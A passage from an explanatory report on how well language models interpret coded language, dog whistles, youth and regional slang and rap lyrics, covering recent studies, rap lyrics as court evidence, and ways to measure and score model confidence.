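These tests start from a list of known codes, which soon goes out of date. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could find codes missing from such a list. Each system received a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had to find the rest. Older methods, which look for words that appear in similar contexts, scored below 6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision (the share of suggestions that are right) with the share of codes found.

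Language models found more terms but made many false suggestions. On 7 million tweets, the small model Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of the remaining dog whistles, but about one in a hundred of its suggestions was on the list. A more cautious system raised this to one in ten but found only 1.5% of the dog whistles. These figures somewhat understate the accuracy of the suggestions, because a real code that was missing from the list counted as an error.

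The systems often missed recent terms, such as "jogger", which became a racist code word in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. But the language models in the study came out in 2023 and 2024, so their training text may well have included "jogger" in its coded sense. It may even have included the list of dog whistles, as Sasse and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore tests whether a model can find a code word without being given it, which is easier than finding one that appeared after the model was trained.

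### Results from 2026

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. Two trained annotators labelled 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, almost all from late 2025 or 2026, and found coded language in 44.8%. The researchers also wrote a guide to 11 ways of encoding meaning, sorted by how a reader recovers it. Some codes use several of these at once. For example, "161" stands for Anti-Fascist Action because its initials, AFA, are the first, sixth and first letters of the alphabet.

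The table shows how often each model correctly identified whether a text contained coded language, with and without the guide in its prompt. The Chinese texts are 800 online reviews that other researchers had labelled.

| Model | English, no guide | English, with guide | Chinese, no guide | Chinese, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
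| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

A program that always answered "not coded" would have scored 55% in English and 51% in Chinese. Without the guide, DeepSeek V4 scored barely above that 51% on the Chinese reviews.

As with GPT-3, the prompt determined how much of its knowledge a model used. GPT-5.4 recognised 59% of the posts with rule-based ciphers without a guide and 95% with one. But two of the four older guides in the comparison made GPT-5.4 slightly less accurate than having no guide, perhaps because they covered fewer kinds of code.

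The new guide also made GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 more likely to mark innocent expressions as coded. With it, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded expressions, up from 48%, but 71% of the expressions it marked were coded, down from 79%. Firoozfar and colleagues say these results can't justify automatic enforcement. Finding a code also doesn't show that a post is harmful, because marginalised people use codes to discuss sensitive subjects safely.

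Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected the Chinese reviews from Google Maps for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. Some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in reviews that look positive or make no sense to outsiders. One such complaint is *bao chi* ("newspaper eat"), which is what *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") can sound like when spoken quickly.

Wan and colleagues tested whether models understood coded reviews by having them predict each customer's star rating. They measured error as the average squared gap between the predicted and actual ratings. GPT-5-mini's error was 0.68 on coded reviews, 0.65 when a blank replaced each code, and 0.55 when the intended meaning replaced it. So the codes seem to have given GPT-5-mini little more information than blanks would have. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 1.90 with the codes and 1.60 with blanks, which suggests that the codes misled it.

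This comparison could easily be adapted to test confidence. A model that can't interpret a code should be about as unsure of the coded review as of the blanked one, and more confident once it sees the code's meaning.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Coded language is rare in ordinary text. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews that they had not selected for coded language and found it in only 19 (0.35%). At such rates, most of the posts that even a good detector flags will contain no coded language.

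Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are coded. A detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 posts. Only 80 of the 575 flagged posts, or 14%, are coded. The table shows the same detector in collections with different shares of coded posts.

| Coded posts in 10,000 | Coded posts caught | Innocent posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
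| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 35 | 28 | 498 | 5% |

A confidence of 0.9 in the detector's flags is about right for the first collection but far too high for the third. To justify 0.9 there, the detector could flag only about 9 innocent posts instead of 495. Most test sets resemble the first collection because researchers deliberately gather coded examples, so confidence that seems well calibrated in a test can be badly wrong in use.

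Overall accuracy makes the detector look better than it is. In the third collection, it classifies 95% of posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

GPT-5-mini caught 80% of the 900 coded reviews in the full set of 7,744, and 69% of its flags were right. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 4.7% of the other reviews. If only 0.35% of reviews were coded and its error rates stayed the same, about 6% of its flags would be right. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because some of the uncoded reviews were included only because they resembled coded ones.

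The share of coded posts depends on where they come from. At least 14% of the 100,000 passages that Kruk and colleagues searched used a dog whistle in its coded sense. The share was this high because every passage contained a known term and many came from controversial forums. A model should therefore give "cosmopolitan" a much lower probability of meaning "Jewish" on a cocktail forum than on a white supremacist one.

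### Gen Alpha slang and regional slang

Outsiders often can't understand slang, even when its users aren't trying to hide anything. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, tested 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, the children born from 2010 onwards. They compared four models with 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. The table gives each group's or model's percentage of correct answers about an expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changes with context, and the expression's possible use to cause harm.

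| | Young people | Moderators | Parents | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98.0 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Context | 96.0 | 45.0 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Possible harm | 92.0 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 42.3 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

The phrase "let him cook" shows why context was difficult. Players in one exchange use it to praise someone who is building well in a game, while a player in another uses it to mock a boastful rival. The phrase would therefore suit the withheld-fact test, with the previous message as the missing fact.

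The adults and the models were about equally bad at recognising possible harm, and differences of a few points between them mean little with so few people and only 100 expressions. The young people's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the study probably exaggerates it. 404 Media reports that Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, recruited 24 friends to help create the list. Friends share slang, and the researchers marked the models' answers against interpretations that young people had approved. Young people from another school or country might have scored lower.

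The prompt also told the models to look for "potential concerns" in each expression. This could lead a model to flag harmless slang as potentially harmful, and the scores for possible harm don't show how often that happened. Researchers could test the models more fairly by including expressions with no harmful use and asking what they mean without mentioning safety.

Regional slang causes similar trouble, even in a language as well documented as English. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) collected 377 slang terms, 313 from Australia and 64 from India. For example, Indian English speakers "prepone" a meeting when they move it earlier, and Australians say "far out" to express surprise. The researchers removed the term from each example sentence and asked seven small models to restore it.

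Given four options, the models chose the right term 44% of the time for Australian terms and 54% for Indian ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Without options, they produced the exact term only 2% to 4% of the time. This lower score understates their comprehension, because several expressions may fit a blank, and a model that writes "wow" instead of "far out" has still understood the sentence.

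Dilsiz and colleagues also had another model write 1,492 new passages with the same terms. When given no options to choose from, the models restored 4% of the terms in the original web examples and 1% in the new passages. They may have done better on the web examples because they had seen them during training, but the new passages were also longer and differed in style. Only one person from each country checked the terms, and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chat models.

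### Building a test that ages well

A test of coded language or slang can become useless within months because the terms change or models learn the answers. Combining several kinds of test items can keep it useful for longer.

| Kind of item | Invented example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent use of a coded word | "Two cosmopolitans and a beer, please." | The writer is ordering cocktails (high confidence) |
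| Dated term | "A jogger nearly knocked me over", posted in 2015 | Someone was out running (high confidence) |
| Term newer than the training data | A post with an expression that first appeared last month | "I don't know this expression" |
| Invented word | "Marcus went full dremmock at dinner." | "I don't know this expression", perhaps with a tentative guess |
| Invented sense of a real word | "Marcus is such a Tuesday." | "I don't know what 'Tuesday' means here" |

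Each item should include the date of the post, and the answer key should include the period when the term had the listed meaning. The same sentence can then appear twice with different dates. "Jogger" in a post from 2015 cannot be the code that arose in 2020. In a post from 2021 it still usually means a runner, but the model should allow for the coded meaning.

To test terms newer than the training data, the tester needs the model's training cutoff date, which developers often publish, and compares terms from before and after it. Suppose a model correctly defines 80% of the older terms with an average confidence of 0.8. If it correctly defines only 30% of the newer terms, its average confidence on them should be near 0.3. If it is still 0.8, the model's confidence doesn't reflect its lower accuracy on newer terms. The tester should turn off web search for this comparison, because the model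 may otherwise look up the new terms.

Tests should score new words separately from new senses of old words. If a model has never seen "skibidi", a nonsense word from Gen Alpha slang, the unfamiliar spelling is at least a sign that it may not know the term. "Cook" is a familiar word and gives no such sign, so a model may stay confident in the only sense it knows, as when it takes "burning down" the gym literally.

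Invented terms are useful because no model can have learned their meaning. The tester should search for each term and ask speakers about it to check that nobody already uses it. Its parts also shouldn't reveal its meaning. In the incel forum's vocabulary, 570 of 1,401 in-group words contained a familiar part such as "maxx", which refers to improving something. A model could reasonably guess that an invented word like "sleepmaxx" means trying to sleep better, so some confidence would be justified.

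Invented terms also fix the flaw in the test of GPT-3. The tester can ask what "dremmock" secretly means, using the same prompts that helped GPT-3 reveal real codes. If the model supplies a hidden meaning, the prompts elicit made-up meanings as well as real ones. Next, the tester can add a few posts that show "dremmock" to mean cancelling plans at the last minute. The model should then explain the sentence about Marcus with much higher confidence. Including a few rare but real terms, such as "prepone", will expose a model that labels every unusual word as unknown.

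The innocent uses in a test should be hard enough to show whether the model has understood the sentence. *The SlangTrack Dataset* (2026) shows one way to do this, by collecting words that have both a slang and an ordinary sense and labelling which sense each sentence uses. The best system scored an F1 of 92% on ordinary uses and 72% on slang ones. A test of dog whistles should also include sentences from people who quote or criticise a code, and from the communities that a word came from. Antisemites use "goy" as a signal, but it is also a Yiddish word for someone who isn't Jewish. Similarly, Wan and colleagues at first suspected that a Beijing dialect expression was a code.

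Half of a test's items can be coded if the tester reports separately what share of coded uses the model caught and what share of innocent uses it flagged. Readers with a rough idea of how common the code is on a platform can then estimate how often a flag there would be right. Testers should keep the current items private and replace them every few months, because published answers can end up in training data. They can use the retired items to check when later models learn the terms and whether the models' confidence rises only after that.

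## Testing how models read rap lyrics

Rap lyrics contain the same slang and coded references as posts, but the "I" in a song may be the writer, a character or a rival the writer is mocking. For example, a song might include these two invented lines: "We slid through Eastgate, two in the whip / Left one leaking, now nobody trips."

In this slang, to "slide" is to drive into a rival's area to attack, a "whip" is a car and "leaking" means bleeding. The lines therefore describe two people who drove to Eastgate and wounded someone. A model that knows the slang can be confident of this reading. It should be less sure of the lines' role in the song, since they might be a boast, a character's words, a quotation or an answer to a rival. It has almost no evidence about whether the writer ever attacked anyone in Eastgate.

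| Question | What would help to settle it | A reasonable answer from the two lines alone |
|---|---|---|
| What do the words mean? | Knowledge of the slang | Two people drove to a rival area and wounded someone (0.95) |
| What do the lines do in the song? | The rest of the song, and any song it answers | Probably a boast (0.6), but perhaps a reply or a character's words |
| Do they report a real event? | Witnesses, police records, the date of writing | "I can't tell from the lyrics" |

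A tester should ask for separate confidence scores on what the slang means and whether the lyrics describe a real event. If a model gives 0.95 confidence that the writer is admitting to an attack, that score may reflect only its confidence about the slang. The same confidence that the story is fiction would be no better justified, since some songs describe real events.

### Rap as evidence in court

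Quinn, Kane and Pritchard (2024), in *Compound Injustice*, found 68 cases in England and Wales between 2020 and 2023 in which police and prosecutors used rap lyrics, videos or recordings. The cases had 252 defendants. Two-thirds of the defendants whose ethnicity was known were Black, and 15% of those whose age was known were under 18 at trial. The researchers found the cases through press reports, legal databases and professional contacts, so they missed some, and they warn that the missed cases may differ from the ones they found.

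Prosecutors more often used the music to suggest a violent mindset, an intention to cause serious harm or gang membership than to present it as a confession. The Justice Gap, a law magazine, describes a case from the report in which prosecutors charged 12 people with murder and cited one rap video as evidence of their gang membership and intentions. None of the 12 rapped in the video or helped to make it, so even a perfect interpretation of its words would have revealed little about them.

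In August 2026, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, defended the use of drill lyrics in criminal trials (Police Oracle, *Met defend use of drill rap lyrics in criminal trials*, 2026). Drill is a style of rap with deliberately threatening lyrics. According to Overton's *Violent Music is Not Evidence of Violent Crime* (2026), the force argues that some musicians disclose real information about violent crimes and that prosecutors should be able to use it.

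Overton, who runs a charity that studies armed violence, partly agrees. He accepts that a lyric might carry weight if it contains a detail only the murderer knew, or a threat that was followed by an attack. He objects to using songs to show what sort of person the defendant is, and supports a legal presumption against admitting creative work as evidence. The rapper Giggs and the singer Billy Bragg signed a letter in February 2026 asking the government to change the law, according to JUSTICE's *Rapper Giggs joins 60+ artists and legal leaders in call for limits* (2026).

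The College of Policing's *Analysing gang-related music linked to serious violence* describes a scheme that the police force set up after a 2021 review found problems with how officers had worded and presented music evidence. Under the scheme, officers who already know gangs and their lyrics take a one-week course in giving expert evidence. Since February 2026, investigators have had to submit any music they want to use as evidence to a central team, which rejects some of it.

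The rules state that drill and rap are "not inherently autobiographical" and that an isolated reference rarely proves much. The music must also bear on a disputed point in the case and date from a meaningful period around the offence. The force is still evaluating the scheme, including how many requests the team rejects, so it is hard to say how strictly officers apply the rules. A model that interprets lyrics could sensibly follow the same rules.

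*Prosecutors used rap lyrics to help sentence a man to death* (Sherman and Lauer, 2026) describes the case of James Broadnax, a Black man convicted of murder after two men were shot dead outside a music studio near Dallas in 2008. After the conviction, prosecutors showed the jury lyrics from his notebook that allegedly referred to gangs and shootings, and argued for a death sentence instead of life in prison. His lawyers said this appealed to racial stereotypes in front of an almost all-white jury. In April 2026, they were asking the US Supreme Court to halt his execution, which was scheduled for April 30.

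The prosecutors answered that Texas law allows evidence about a defendant's reputation at sentencing, and that Broadnax should have raised the objection in earlier appeals. The jury had already found him guilty, so the lyrics mattered as evidence of his character. A model has no sound way to judge someone's character from a notebook of lyrics, even if it understands all the slang.

Erik Nielson, a co-author of *Rap on Trial*, told Sherman and Lauer that he had found about 700 court cases involving rap lyrics. A New York Times writer who looked for other kinds of lyrics in trials since 1950 found four cases. Three were thrown out, and a court overturned the conviction in the fourth. The searches may not have been equally thorough, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

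In April 2026 Maryland became the third US state to pass a law limiting the use of creative work as evidence. The law requires a factual connection between the work and the charges. Jeff Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, says such laws are hard to write because legislators don't want to exclude evidence that is truly relevant.

### The same words labelled rap or country

Labelling a lyric as rap can change how human readers react to it. *Rap as Evidence* (2022) describes a 1996 experiment by Carrie Fried, who used a verse in which the singer shoots a deputy. She told some people it was from a rap song and others it was from a country song, and their reactions differed sharply. The verse actually came from "Bad Man's Blunder", which the folk group the Kingston Trio released in 1960.

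Two decades later, Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), researchers at the University of California, Irvine, repeated the test in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*. They recruited Americans online, gave them violent lyrics with a randomly chosen label and asked how much they agreed with 14 statements about the song. Some statements were about how offensive the song was or whether it should be regulated, and others were about how literal it was, such as whether it was based on a real experience.

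The table shows how much the rap label raised people's ratings compared with the country label. The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Lyrics | People recruited | Overall negative reaction | How literal the lyrics seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad Man's Blunder" | 126 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| "A Boy Named Sue" (Johnny Cash) | 244 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| "Bad Man's Blunder", with the songwriter's race stated | 325 | 0.31 | No significant effect |

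Readers' overall reaction was worse under the rap label in every experiment. The evidence that people take rap more literally is weaker, because that effect was only just significant in the first experiment and disappeared in the largest. The effect was also modest, with readers giving the Johnny Cash verse an average literalness score of 4.81 out of 9 as rap and 4.31 as country. Both scores are below the neutral 5, so even readers who thought the verse was rap did not, on average, treat it as a true story.

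The largest experiment also gave some people no genre label. Their overall ratings averaged 4.06, close to country (4.10) and well below rap (4.72). So the rap label seems to have made reactions harsher, while the country label had little effect. The songwriter's stated race made no significant difference, although people may still associate rap with stereotypes about Black men.

Reading lyrics more literally when they are labeled rap would be reasonable if rappers describe their own lives more often than country singers do, but the experiments did not measure how often either kind of song is true. It is harder to find an innocent reason for wanting the same words regulated more when they are presented as rap.

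Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Character judgements of rap music fans*, found that lyrics can affect how people judge even someone who only listens to them. They described an 18-year-old Black athlete to 300 people in Australia and the United States, who rated how capable of murder the athlete seemed on a six-point scale. When the athlete was male and faced no accusation, the average rating was 2.37 without lyrics and 3.24 when people also saw violent, misogynistic lyrics from his favourite song. Saying that he was on trial for murdering a former girlfriend, without showing lyrics, raised the average about as much, to 3.21.

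In a second experiment, Putter and colleagues showed the lyrics to all 504 people and either labelled them as rap, metal, pop or electronic dance music or gave no label. The label made no significant difference to how capable of murder or how sexually aggressive people thought the fan was. Most people ignored the label, so this result doesn't show that they had no prejudice about rap. Of those who named a genre, 81% said the song was rap, including 90% of those told it was pop.

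Dunbar and colleagues had avoided this problem with the Johnny Cash verse by first asking 35 other people to guess its genre. About a third said country, a fifth said rap and a fifth said rock. Tests that swap labels for a model need a similar check, because a model will probably also recognise obvious rap even if the prompt labels it as another genre.

According to Putter and colleagues, people in a related 2018 experiment were more likely to assume that a songwriter belonged to a gang or had a criminal record when they thought the lyrics were rap. California's Assembly Bill 2799 (2022) cites that experiment, according to Dunbar's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

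### How much a violent line can prove

A line is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to write it than innocent people. Suppose a suspect has a 5% chance of having taken part in a shooting, based on other evidence, and police then find a violent line in the suspect's notebook. Suppose also that 70% of guilty writers and 60% of innocent writers would have written such a line (both rates are invented).

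Out of 1,000 suspects like this one, 50 are guilty, and 35 of them wrote a violent line. Of the 950 who are innocent, 570 also wrote one. So 35 of the 605 suspects who wrote a violent line are guilty. Knowing that a suspect wrote one raises the probability of guilt only from 5% to 5.8%, because violent boasting is a convention of drill and innocent writers do it often.

The Metropolitan Police's argument is much stronger for a line with a specific detail. Suppose the writer names the place where the attacker dropped the gun, a location police never made public. If 2% of guilty writers would include this detail and 0.02% of innocent writers would include it by chance, the probability that the writer is guilty rises from 5% to 84%. But nobody can tell from the lyric alone whether the detail is correct or was secret, so someone has to compare it with the case file.

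How investigators find a line also affects how much it proves. Nielson says that when someone is charged with a shooting, prosecutors look for lyrics that mention a shooting. Suppose a guilty writer has a 3% chance of naming the right street in any one song, and an innocent writer has a 1% chance. If police examine a single song and find the street, the probability of guilt rises from 5% to about 14%. If they search a hundred songs, they will find at least one mention for about 95% of guilty writers and 63% of innocent ones. Knowing only that this search found a mention raises the probability of guilt from 5% to about 7%.

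A tester can turn these sums into test items. The model first reads a summary of a case and estimates the probability of guilt, then reads the lyric and estimates again. If a stock boast raises its estimate from 5% to 40%, that implies the line is about 13 times as likely to come from a guilty writer as from an innocent one. The tester can ask the model to justify that ratio. Another version supplies the two rates in the prompt, to test whether the model can do the sum without having to guess them.

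### What tests of models have covered

*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) included lyrics in an early test of how well language models understand African American English (AAE). The researchers collected 346 short texts from six sources, such as tweets, interviews and focus groups. Fifty-seven of the texts came from 27 hip-hop songs by nine Black artists. Four annotators who speak AAE rewrote the texts in standard English, keeping the meaning and tone as close as they could.

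The researchers asked four models, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, to translate the texts in both directions. AAE speakers rated a sample of the results for meaning, tone and dialect. In a separate task, GPT-3 and two smaller models had to predict missing words. Overall, the models had more trouble interpreting and producing AAE than standard English. All of these models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

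The lyrics averaged only nine words each, which is enough to test whether a model recognizes a phrase but seldom enough to show the phrase's role in a song. One example in the paper is a prompt for a standard English version of a line that begins "and ain't sixteen years old". The translation begins "And he is not sixteen years old". Nothing in the line indicates that the person is male, or even that it is about someone other than the singer. A careful translation would leave the subject out or mark it as a guess.

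Translation can also change how threatening a lyric seems. Deas and colleagues note that models tend to avoid offensive words and neutralise text, so they measured how many offensive words each translation removed. An investigator who reads only the translation may miss the friendly tone of an insult because the swear words are gone, or may think a real threat is milder than it was.

*From Culture to Code* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 2 on African American English slang, but not on lyrics. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by the software vendor OwnYourAI, the models often took "pretty girl" as an ordinary compliment, although it can also be a nickname for members of Alpha Kappa Alpha, a historically Black sorority. It also reports that the models took "big back", a playful remark about someone's size, to be about money.

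Like "cook" in Gen Alpha slang, these are familiar words with a special meaning. Lyrics use many such words, including "slid" and "leaking" in the invented lines. The three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may handle the same terms better.

Deas and colleagues warn that models that understand AAE could make it easier for police to monitor Black communities. A model that can translate slang but can't recognize the limits of its understanding might be especially risky, because it would produce convincing translations and then mistake boasts for reports of crimes.

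### Writing items about lyrics

The withheld-fact test used for irony also works for lyrics. Suppose a shooting took place in Eastgate in June, and a tester asks a model about the two invented lines, adding one fact at a time in separate conversations. The model should give the same meaning for the slang each time.

| Added fact | What the lines do in the song | Chance that they report the June shooting |
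|---|---|---|
| The writer recorded the song in May | Little change | Falls to almost zero |
| A rival's song says that the writer's friends never dare to enter Eastgate | Probably a reply to the rival | Little change |
| The writer copied the lines from a song released years earlier | A quotation | Falls sharply |
| The next line gives a true detail of the shooting that police kept secret | Little change | Rises sharply |
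| The writer plays the drums | No change | No change |

The recording date is especially useful. Nielson told Sherman and Lauer that prosecutors present lyrics written before a crime as evidence of motive and lyrics written afterwards as a confession. A song from May can't report a shooting in June, so a model that calls it a confession is wrong. But the song might express a plan or a threat, so the tester should ask separately whether the lines describe the shooting and whether the writer was involved in it.

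Quotations need separate test items because a model can understand every word of a quoted lyric and still mistake it for the writer's own experience. In the Chicago research on gang-related tweets, a local expert's knowledge of a Lil Durk song prevented a tweet from being mislabeled as aggressive. A tester can show the model lines that a writer borrowed from a little-known song, then reveal the source. The model should then become less confident that the writer is describing his or her own life.

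For a genre-label swap, the tester gives the model the same verse labeled as rap, labeled as country and with no label, and asks all three questions about it each time. People who don't take part in the main test should confirm that the verse suits either genre. The tester should also ask the model for the verse's genre, because the test can't show whether the label matters if the model ignores it. The tester should repeat each prompt, as in a dialect test.

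Suppose a model gives verses an average probability of 0.20 of describing real events when they have no genre label, 0.21 when they are labelled country and 0.35 when they are labelled rap. The rap label raises the estimate by 0.15, and the model should be able to give a reason. The label may justify reading slang differently, because "whip" is more likely to mean a car in a rap song than in a song about horses. Justifying the higher probability would require evidence that violent lines are more often true in rap.

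The verses used by Fried and by Dunbar and colleagues are unsuitable for testing models, because models may recognize them. Dunbar and colleagues excluded people who knew the songs, which removed only 1, 13 and 11 people from their three experiments. The lyrics of "A Boy Named Sue" probably appear many times in a large language model's training data, so the model is likely to identify it as a Johnny Cash song whatever the prompt says.

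Fans publish line-by-line explanations of famous rap songs on websites such as Genius, and these probably end up in models' training data. A model can then repeat a fan's explanation without being able to interpret a new verse. High confidence that is justified for a famous song may be badly misplaced for verses in a teenager's notebook. The fan's explanation may also be a guess, which the model repeats as fact. Deas and colleagues used lyrics from prominent artists, so the models they tested may have been repeating fans' explanations.

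Testers could pay rappers to write new verses, then keep the verses private. Each rapper would explain the slang and the purpose of every line, and the testers would use these explanations as an answer key. They would then compare the model's accuracy and confidence on the new verses with its accuracy and confidence on famous ones. If the model is less accurate on the new verses, it should also be less confident, as it should be with slang newer than its training data.

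Testers would find it harder to get an answer key for whether a lyric is true, because they shouldn't ask rappers to confess to crimes. They could instead ask each rapper for two verses about harmless events, one real and one invented, such as a car breaking down or a quarrel with a landlord. Other rappers and the model would then try to tell which event was real.

If experienced rappers do no better than chance, a model told that half the verses are true should give each one a probability near 0.5. A model that gives 0.9 to the verses with the most vivid details is probably treating good writing as evidence that the events happened. Even a model that did well on this test might fail on violent lyrics, since a rapper has more reason to invent a shooting than a broken-down car.

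## Getting a confidence from the model and scoring it

Every test described above compares a model's confidence in its readings with how often those readings are right, so the tester needs a confidence score for each reading. The three usual ways to get one can give very different scores for the same reading.

Suppose a tester shows a model the gym post and asks, "Is this a threat? Answer yes or no." Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.93, the tester can use 0.93 as the model's confidence. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities, but companies often withhold them for commercial models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. The method also works best for one-word answers. If a model reasons at length first,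 the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes "yes", so the probability of "yes" may be close to 1 even if the reasoning expressed a lot of doubt.

The tester can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes one query and works with any chat model. *ConfidenceBench* prompts for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 50 means a coin flip. But the number is only more generated text and may have little to do with the answer's chance of being right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

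The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. If eight of ten answers are "yes", the confidence in "yes" is 0.8. This also works with any chat model, but it takes ten queries instead of one, and the tester has to let the answers vary by leaving some randomness in the model's choice of words or by rephrasing the question.

### When every answer contains the same mistake

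All three methods can fail on a model that has learned only the literal sense of "burn down". The table shows invented results for such a model.

| Method | What the tester needs | Confidence that the gym post is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | Access to token probabilities, one query | 0.98 |
| Stated percentage | An ordinary chat, one query | 0.95 |
| Agreement among answers | An ordinary chat, ten or more queries | 1.00 (ten answers out of ten) |

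Agreement fails worst here, because identical answers always give 1. The other two numbers could still be lower, for example if the model has learned that teenagers' posts often contain slang it doesn't know.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, provide the best evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks its consistency more closely than its agreement with people. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They ran twelve versions of the task three times each, varying details such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. Six versions asked the model to state its confidence.

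Across all seven models, confidence in the hate speech labels differed by an average of 6 percentage points from how often the model gave the same label in another version of the task, and by 11 points from how often the label matched the majority of human annotators. For offensive language, the gaps were 5 and 16 points. GPT-5.4's confidence was an especially good predictor of its own labels. Its confidence in its hate speech labels averaged 94%, and the gap was under 1 point against its own labels in other versions but 17.5 points against a randomly chosen annotator. A single annotator is a harsh standard, since people also disagree with one another, and people from the tweeters' own communities might have labelled the tweets differently. Even so, a moderator would be badly misled by treating GPT-5.4's 94% as the chance that a person would agree.

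False information in the prompt can make a model's confidence less reliable. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three small models factual questions 15 times each, with no supporting passage, with a correct one, or with one that another model had rewritten to contain a plausible error. With the false passages, the models often gave consistently wrong answers, even to questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage. An uncertainty measure computed from the token scores stayed low on those questions. A false claim in a user's profile could similarly lead a model to misread that user's slurs with high confidence.

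To account for repeated mistakes, testers can use an answer key to check how often a model's unanimous answers are right. In the study by Kruk and colleagues, GPT-4's unanimous "coded" labels warranted a confidence of about 0.85 instead of 1. Testers can also ask several different models, though these may all lack the same knowledge. Another option is to suggest the missing reading ("Could this be about a dance contest?") and see whether the answer changes, but the model may just agree with the suggestion.

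Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also estimate confidence from that activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether their answers are accurate, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Reading this signal and adjusting the model's activity to match it greatly reduced the error in stated confidence. Zhou, Medina and Chawla also found that programs trained on internal activity detected wrong answers better than the token scores did. Training or checking such a program still requires answers labeled right or wrong, and for slang those labels have to come from insiders.

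Asking for a confidence can also change the answer. In the study by Reiter and colleagues, the request raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1 point. Showing the model six tweets at once lowered its average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. So a tester should use the same prompt format throughout and run some items without asking for a confidence to see whether the answers change.

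### Three scores for ten readings

The table shows a model's readings of ten invented examples, with an answer key written by people who know the speech and the situation. The Brier score below uses the last column.

| Passage | Model's reading | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She be working." | She works regularly | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| "She ate." (under a singer's video) | Praise for the singer | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
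| "Two cosmopolitans and a beer, please." | An order for drinks | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| "Thanks for nothing." | A complaint | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| "He be in his office by 7:30." | He was there that day | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| "Can we prepone the meeting?" | A request to hold it earlier | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| "Let him cook." (about a boastful rival) | Mockery | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| "So glad the band played until two." (from a sleepless neighbour) | Sincere thanks | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
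| "We're burning that gym down Friday." | A threat of arson | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| "Left one leaking." (in a drill song) | A pipe was dripping | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the readings into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of readings in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

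Of the five readings with a confidence of 0.9, four are right, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Of the five with 0.6, two are right, so the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each group contains half the readings, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The result can depend on how the tester draws the groups, because a wide group may combine overconfident and underconfident readings whose errors cancel out.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right reading and 0 for a wrong one:

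Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

The squared errors in the table add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225, where lower is better. The mistake about the manager's office accounts for more than a third of the total because the model gave its wrong answer a confidence of 0.9.

A model can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence. If its real chance of being right is *q* and it reports *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

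AUROC measures only ranking. The tester compares every right reading with every wrong one, and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right reading has higher confidence + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

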